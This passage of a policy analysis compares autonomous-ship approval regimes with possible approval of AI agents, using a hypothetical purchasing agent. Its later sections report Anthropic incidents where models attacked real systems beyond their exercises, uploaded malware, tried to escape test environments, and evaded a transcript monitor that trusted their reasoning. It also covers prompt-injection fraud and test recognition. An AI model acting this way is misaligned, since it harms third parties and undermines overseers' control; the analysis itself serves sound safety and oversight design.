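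The 135-metre container ship *Genbu* followed in January 2026. ClassNK certified it on 26 January, and the transport ministry passed it two days later. It entered service between Kobe and Tokyo on 30 January, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). The 174-metre *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, which carries farm produce from Hokkaido, passed the ministry's inspection on 9 February, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Japan’s 1st RORO Autonomous Vessel Certification* (2026). The fourth ship, *Mikage*, was due to enter service by March.

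The ministry's inspection is a legal requirement. In practice, owners also need classification to get hull insurance and loans.

The inspection includes tests of the sensors, the collision-avoidance planner and other components. In 2022, sea trials in an earlier stage of the programme included congested waters in Tokyo Bay and a 750-kilometre voyage of more than 18 hours, but a ship can make many such voyages without a dangerous encounter. The route of *Hokuren Maru No. 2* may be a harder test because it has thick fog and many fishing boats.

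Descriptions of the crew's role vary. The Nippon Foundation compares the ships' functions to Level 4 for self-driving cars, meaning that the system needs no human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions, and its *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* calls *Genbu*'s navigation system crewless. But Riviera, a maritime news service, describes semi-autonomous voyages with a crew that monitors the system. *Genbu*'s class notation, AUTO-Nav2(All), identifies a ship with an autonomous navigation system that ClassNK has approved, according to MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026). The certificates are therefore much stronger evidence that Japan accepts the system with seafarers on board than that it would accept the system without them.

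### Norway moves people ashore one job at a time

*Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric container ship, is the best-known autonomous ship project. When the ship was new, Kongsberg, which supplied its technology, expected it to be certified as autonomous after two years of testing, but the process has taken much longer. People are still on the bridge at all times, as the law requires, although Kongsberg says the crew has fallen from five to three.

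The chief engineer's job was the first to move ashore. One chief engineer in a control centre now oversees *Yara Birkeland* and two electric cargo vessels, which Kongsberg names as *Marit* and *Therese*. DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority supervised the testing. According to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, the next goal as of June 2026 was approval to move the navigator ashore, then the captain. While *Marit* awaited final approval, it had two people on board who could take control if necessary.

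If two ships need help at the same time, one of the problems raised in the previous section, the plan for supervising several ships has a second crew ashore take over one of them. This reduces the savings, because the second crew has to be available.

Reach Subsea's 24-metre *Reach Remote 1* already sails with nobody on board, inspecting the seabed and offshore gas equipment. In October 2025, Norway permitted it to operate without a support vessel nearby, which began the final phase towards full certification (Reach Subsea, *Reach Remote 1*, 2025). Kongsberg says that the Norwegian Maritime Authority first required extensive reports and risk assessments.

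By May 2026, Norway had certified the vessel under the IMO's 2013 procedure for equivalents, with DNV as the independent verifier. Britain then accepted the certificate for work in its waters. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency explains in *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) that the procedure closely matched its own guidance, so it didn't have to repeat the checks.

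Offshore Source's *Norwegian-Flagged USV Make History in UK Port* (2026) describes *Reach Remote 1* as remotely operated from Norway, although the British agency calls it fully autonomous. WorkBoat reported when the ship was delivered that autonomous functions would be added in stages as the technology matured. An uncrewed ship can therefore have a person making most of its decisions, and may leave fewer of them to software than a crewed ship such as *Genbu* does.

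In service, seagulls have also nested on the vessel's satellite antennas and occasionally disrupted its connection to the operators ashore, a hazard that few risk workshops would have listed.

### Has anyone certified a learned controller?

The table lists the learned parts that public descriptions identify. "None identified" does not mean that a system has none.

| System | Approver and decision | Conditions and human role | Public evidence | Learned parts |
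|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTONOMAST | DNV: approval in principle, November 2026 | No permission to operate; designed for remote supervision | Over 10,000 hours of operation by 2024 | None identified |
| HiNAS Control | DNV: type approval, April 2026 | Decision support for an officer on watch | Checks of alarms, displays and ship control; over 500 orders | AI combines navigation data; no learned control identified |
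| Conditional unmanned bridge | No approval; ABS is reviewing the concept | Low-risk ocean passages, with a crew on board | Study began in June 2026 | None identified |
| *Saildrone Surveyor* | ABS: classification, August 2025 | Ocean voyages with nobody on board | Class certificate | None identified |
| *Olympia Dream Seto*, *Genbu*, *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Japanese government: inspections, December 2025 to February 2026; ClassNK also certified the last two | Coastal routes; a crew monitors *Genbu* | Component tests and demonstration voyages | None identified |
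| *Reach Remote 1* | Norway: certified by May 2026; accepted by Britain | Offshore inspection, with operators ashore | Risk assessments and commercial surveys | None identified |
| *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit*, *Therese* | Norway and DNV: supervised the chief engineer's move ashore | Navigator and captain still on board | Trials with one engineer for three ships | Machine learning in *Yara Birkeland*'s training; no learned control identified |

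A limited search found no commercial ship certified to manoeuvre under the control of a system trained by reinforcement learning. One may still exist, because a supplier can obtain approval without publishing how its software chooses a manoeuvre.

The word "AI" in an announcement does little to show which parts of a system are learned. DNV calls HiNAS Control AI-based and says it uses AI to integrate data from different navigation tools. That suggests the system's perception is learned, but the planner that uses its output could be entirely conventional. Kongsberg mentions machine learning in connection with *Yara Birkeland*, but the approval that moved the ship's chief engineer ashore covers the machinery, not the steering.

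Yoshioka and Hashimoto argued in 2024 that collision-avoidance AI of this kind cannot be used in actual navigation until people can understand its decisions. The IMO's code is less strict if its paragraph on explainability is read leniently. Learned controllers have also steered real vessels in experiments, including the large ferry and the 17-ton vessel described earlier. A successful experiment shows that such a controller can work, but an approver also needs to know how often it fails.

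Outsiders cannot work that out from the public evidence, which consists mostly of milestones, hours and orders. Even published failure rates would be hard to compare. An ABS vice president writes in *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) that the industry has no common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation, and suggests standardised virtual tests.

For now, a developer with a reinforcement learning policy cannot cite *Genbu* or HiNAS Control as a precedent without evidence that their controllers were also learned. Administrations could easily make future approvals more informative. The record attached to the IMO's certificate already lists a ship's limitations and fallback states, and an Administration could add whether perception, planning and control each contain a learned model, and which version it tested. This would reveal very little about a supplier's design, but it would show ports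 and other flag States what the first Administration had accepted.

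## Applying ship approval methods to general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse websites, write and run programs, and use email or payment accounts. The same agent might book a flight and repair a database, whereas a ship's learned controller has one job and a fixed list of inputs. But both can act without waiting for a person, and an examiner can't predict what either will do by reading its parameters.

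Some researchers want to treat the most capable AI models (frontier models) like other technology that can cause disasters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure could cause deaths or significant property damage, and finds that frontier models fit this definition in some uses. The paper is about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. DNV's assurance case is one version. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and civil infrastructure, where engineers believe they can often prevent catastrophic accidents by learning from near misses. It recommends that auditors review AI companies' safety cases together with the raw test results.

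The comparison with ships is an extrapolation from the maritime rules. Most of the evidence about agents comes from documents by Microsoft and by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but the comparison does not come from either company.

### A purchasing agent

In this invented example, a manufacturer wants an agent to buy office and workshop supplies. Employees email their requests to it. The agent compares prices on suppliers' websites, sometimes writing a small program to do so, and places about 10,000 orders a year with a company payment card. If the IMO's approval process applied, the manufacturer would need documents and safeguards like these:

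| Item | For the purchasing agent | Nearest thing AI companies already produce |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations (ConOps) | What the agent buys, for whom, and which decisions people make | Internal requirements for particular kinds of use |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | 60 approved suppliers, orders up to €2,000, requests from verified employees | Lists of uses that are out of scope |
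| Risk assessment | Fake invoices, duplicate orders, leaked prices | Risk reports, mostly about catastrophes |
| Fallback state | Hold unfinished orders, save a record, notify the purchasing manager | Training to stop when a task is impossible |
| Independent override | The manager can block the card and the email account | Monitors that block dangerous actions |
| Verification and validation (V and V) plan | Simulated orders, frauds and faults, with pass marks set in advance | Tests before release |
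| Trial certificate | Three months in which a person approves every order | Private previews |
| Logs | Every request, web page, action and model version | Transcripts of tests and internal use |
| Review after updates | New tests before a new model places orders | Tests of each new model, and change logs |

AI companies therefore produce something for every row, but mostly for a model as a whole. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds for dangers such as offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 Model Card* lists out-of-scope uses, but for an image generator, which needs much less of an ODD than an agent does. The system card that accompanies each new Claude model reports on a standard set of behaviour tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). None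 of these documents could show whether an agent will pay the right supplier. The manufacturer would have to show that, just as a shipowner has to show that a type-approved controller suits a particular ship.

The IMO's distinctions between states work fairly well for purchasing:

1. A supplier's website goes down, and the agent orders from another approved supplier. This is a degraded state, and work may continue.
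2. An email announces that a supplier has a new bank account. The operational envelope does not allow payments to new accounts, so the agent enters its fallback state, and the purchasing manager phones the supplier.
3. The agent pays the new account anyway. It is now in an unsafe state, so the manager blocks the card and calls the bank.

Stopping is usually safer for an agent than for a ship, because a stopped ship can drift aground. But if the agent stops after ordering a replacement part and before cancelling the original order, the manufacturer pays for both. The fallback routine has to handle half-finished tasks like this one.

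The manufacturer can also enforce much of the ODD. A shipowner cannot control fog, but a bank can refuse payments above €2,000 or to accounts that are not on a list. If the bank also limits the card to €10,000 a day, the agent cannot lose more than that per day through the card, whatever the model does, even after an update. The limit does not prevent other kinds of harm, such as emailing a confidential price list to a competitor.

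Suppose the manufacturer will tolerate one payment to a fraudster every ten years, or one per 100,000 orders. By the 3/n rule, it needs 300,000 simulated orders without such a payment. These tests would cost much more with a large language model than with a small steering network. At 20 cents per simulated order, they would cost €60,000, and the manufacturer would have to pay again after each update. The three-month trial provides only about 2,500 orders, which, if none fails, supports a failure rate below about one in 800. Every order that the human approver rejects should count as a possible failure, as with officers' corrections to HiNAS Control.

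### Models that did not recognise the real internet

Under the IMO's code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD). Anthropic has described four incidents that were an unplanned test of whether general-purpose models can do this.

All four happened in cybersecurity exercises, built by the same outside company, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a secret piece of text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. None of the instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

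| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages; 15 outside systems installed it | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its practice target shut down | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
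| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and deleted a user account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into another organisation's machine | Part of the exercise |

In ODD terms, the models left their domain when they reached the internet. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence of this. Anthropic later showed the results of its actions to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the results as real for only about 1 percent of its actions.

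Detection alone would not have been enough either. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan and added evidence that the systems were real. The model then wrote that the systems might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. Telling the model explicitly that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

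This suggests that checks on whether a model is still within its ODD should not rely solely on the model doing the work. The organisers could have run a simple program that tried to reach a public website and ended the exercise if it succeeded. The program would also have needed to try routes through the practice computers, because the internal research model reached the internet through them. A separate copy of the model, given each result but not the task, might catch subtler departures from the ODD. Before relying on such a copy, an approver should also test it on results from real simulations to measure how often it raises false alarms.

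Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but assumed it had permission to attack. In Anthropic's replays, it accessed the company's system about 69 percent of the time. A record showing that the business was several years old made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23 percent, and the remaining access was mostly to read data. A note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

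An agent's ODD therefore needs to state its permissions as well as its working conditions. The purchasing agent's list of approved suppliers should identify each one by its web address and bank account, because another company may have a similar name.

The purchasing agent is unlikely to behave as badly as these models did. The models in the exercises ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic expects such behaviour to be rare in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model for a cyberattack. But some models have also tried to leave a closed test environment without being given a hacking task. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that the model could not complete within the rules, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

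### Failing the task first

Among companies' rules for their models, the closest parallel to a ship's fallback state is in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that they also may not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning.

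The comparison with ships is again an extrapolation, and a limited one. The rule "fail the task" establishes which goal comes first, but a ship's fallback state also defines what the ship does next. The rule would forbid the purchasing agent from paying an unapproved account, but the manufacturer would still have to decide what happens to the half-finished order.

A written rule is also not evidence that a model follows it. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to publish a revised version late in 2026 to guide its models from 2027. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against written specifications of how models should behave, and the best average score was 84 percent. Current models may do better than those older ones, but an approver should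 still ask for a measured rate of compliance.

Anthropic's incidents provide some evidence that a fallback must be available early to work reliably. The internal research model's target shut down partway through the exercise. In replays, Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When Anthropic replayed from a later point, after the model had started to consider whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

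An agent also needs a working way to end its task. After making its own target unreachable, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end the task with a command, which failed because of a configuration error. The model tried seven more times, and later broke into the other organisation's machine. A fault test like those the IMO's code requires for fallback states would probably have found the broken command in minutes.

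Developers can also train a model to stop. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible to complete honestly and that reward the model only for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 trained with a wider range of tasks that teach appropriate limits scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released version. Such training makes the model more likely to stop, but an approver should not treat this as an independent fallback, because the same network still controls whether the model stops.

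### An override that the model cannot ignore

A message telling the purchasing agent to stop might look like an override. Anthropic tested a similar message by replaying the moments before Mythos 5 took harmful actions and adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
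| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder quickly lost its effect as the model continued its own work, and even at its best it failed one time in ten. The IMO's code requires an override to be independent of the system it controls. Blocking the model's payment card meets that requirement, unlike giving the model an instruction.

Monitors also need to be independent of the systems they check. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The ferry had a similar weakness, because its steering software and operator's display used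 the same camera network.

But removing the reasoning does not always help. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model eventually wrote that it had caused harm. A purchasing manager would do better with a monitor that also receives data from elsewhere, such as the bank's payment records.

Anthropic's newest monitors, which can halt a run in progress, reliably caught the recorded incidents. This is encouraging, but a test on known incidents shows little about how well they would catch unfamiliar ones.

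### Keeping logs long enough

The IMO's code asks ships to keep operational data for at least 30 days. That minimum would have been too short for Anthropic, because the early version of Opus 4.6 caused its incident in January 2026 and Anthropic didn't discover it until August. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

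Anthropic also used old logs to correct its explanation of the incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described them as closer to operational failures and concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the models said. In replays, for instance, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers when asked about it, but in 27 percent when also told that operators would not read the reply.

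The purchasing agent's logs should therefore include its written reasoning, but an investigator should treat this as a clue instead of a faithful explanation.

### A job without fixed limits

Ship approval starts from a bounded operation, which a general-purpose agent doesn't have. Such an agent might do anything a person can do with a computer, and that range is too broad to define as an operational design domain (ODD) or to test.

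Regulators could approve one deployment at a time, assessing the language model only for a specific use, such as buying supplies from 60 companies with a limited payment card. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a division of responsibility that would suit this approach, with separate duties for developers and deployers and extra requirements for riskier uses. DNV similarly has separate processes for qualifying a system and a whole ship.

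This reply works for the purchasing agent but gives up much of the flexibility that makes general-purpose agents attractive. The manufacturer could not use its agent to negotiate a lease next week without another review. A regulator could reserve full approval for uses with serious consequences, much as the IMO requires more analysis for more novel technology, and let the manufacturer handle the rest under ordinary company rules.

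An agent can also go beyond a narrow task on its own. The internal research model was assigned a target and began scanning other machines after that target disappeared. Approving an agent for one deployment therefore makes sense only if its accounts and network access are limited to that deployment.

There is also no general level of safety for these agents to match. Purchasing does have a good benchmark, because the manufacturer can give its human buyers and the agent the same sample of last year's requests and compare their mistakes. But ten copies of one model might all fall for the same fake invoice on the same afternoon, which ten human buyers are unlikely to do. The comparison should therefore include the largest loss from a single cause as well as the average error rate.

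This comparison is impossible for work that no person has done before. The regulator and the manufacturer would have to agree directly on an acceptable level of risk, as the IMO's 2013 procedure allows when no standard exists. The limits on the agent's card would at least make the possible financial loss explicit.

### Attackers and artificial tests

Unlike the waves a ship's controller handles, a fraudster can search for weaknesses in a purchasing agent, for example by hiding text on a web page that tells the agent to use a new bank account. Suppose only one wording in a million works. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who found it could use it on every order. The 3/n rule does not apply here because the fraudster chooses what the agent reads.

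Falsification, the deliberate search for failures, is the better model. A regulator could pay specialists to attack the agent with fake suppliers and web pages, though they might miss an attack that a fraudster later finds. A stronger safeguard is to enforce the most important limits outside the model. If the bank pays only accounts on an approved list, a hidden instruction cannot send money to a new one, and the examiner can test the bank's rule without finding every wording that deceives the model. The rule's reliability depends on how changes to the list are controlled, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

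Ships also have this problem to some extent, since their AIS signals can be false. The main difference is scale. A purchasing agent reads text from strangers all day, and it also receives its instructions as text.

Tests have another weakness if the model can recognise them. Anthropic reconstructed the incidents in simulation and ran a version with no permitted solution 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

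This may mean that the models behave well whenever people could really be hurt, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. Or it may mean that they conclude too easily that nothing is real, as Mythos 5 did on the actual internet. Anthropic also warns that the program running the tests tries to provoke misconduct, so the percentages do not predict failure rates in ordinary use. A model could also behave better in tests than in service, which is at least as worrying for approval.

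Trials of purchasing agents can largely avoid an artificial environment that the agent might recognise. The agent can handle genuine requests, suppliers and prices, with a person checking each order just before the bank pays, so only the last step differs from normal use. The manufacturer can also count paying a fraudster as a failure even if the agent wrote that the fraudster was simulated. This rule would be unreasonable in a hacking exercise, where the agent's job is to attack simulated systems, but a purchasing agent has no good reason to pay a fraudster, real or simulated.

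Testing for rare frauds would still require artificial cases, because three months of genuine orders may not include any fraud. The manufacturer could mix a few invented requests into the real ones and keep the proportion secret.

### Approving each update

Retraining a steering network means testing it again. A manufacturer that rents a language model has even less control over when its model changes, because the supplier decides when to release a new version and may withdraw the old one. The contract should keep the version fixed and give the manufacturer time to test any replacement. The bank's limits, the override and the test orders would still apply to a new model, but the agent's test scores would not.

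Small changes for the worse are hard to detect. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct.

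A simple calculation shows how much testing a small difference can require. Suppose the purchasing agent's old model mishandles 2 percent of simulated frauds and the new one 3 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of tests for each version is about

n = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

In 150 tests of each model, the old one would be expected to fail 3 times and the new one 4.5 times, a difference an examiner could easily mistake for chance. A regulator could require the manufacturer to show that the new model is not worse by more than an agreed amount. Under that rule, running too few tests to detect a difference would count against the update instead of in its favour.

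### Who would do the work of a classification society?

AI agents have no equivalent of a classification society yet, but some organisations do parts of such a society's work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviews Anthropic's risk reports. In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the company's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low.

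In a separate review of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An early version had broken into another organisation's machine during a test in January, but nobody knew this until August. That version was never the one in public use, so METR's statement was still correct. But an absence of known incidents is much stronger evidence if someone has searched the logs for them.

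METR has also agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and employees for eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. This is closer to an accident investigation than to a class survey. Unlike a classification society, which can withhold a ship's certificate, METR can only publish its criticism.

Government testers are closer to an Administration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing and reported in August that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. Such testing could inform a decision on the underlying model, but someone would still have to examine the manufacturer's card limits, supplier list and fallback routine.

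*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that frontier AI has too few qualified auditors, but says that independent product-testing laboratories grew once there was enough demand. Insurers might create similar demand for audits of agents, for instance by covering fraud losses only if an outside examiner has tested the agent's payment limits and override. These tests would be manageable for a new profession because neither requires understanding the language model.
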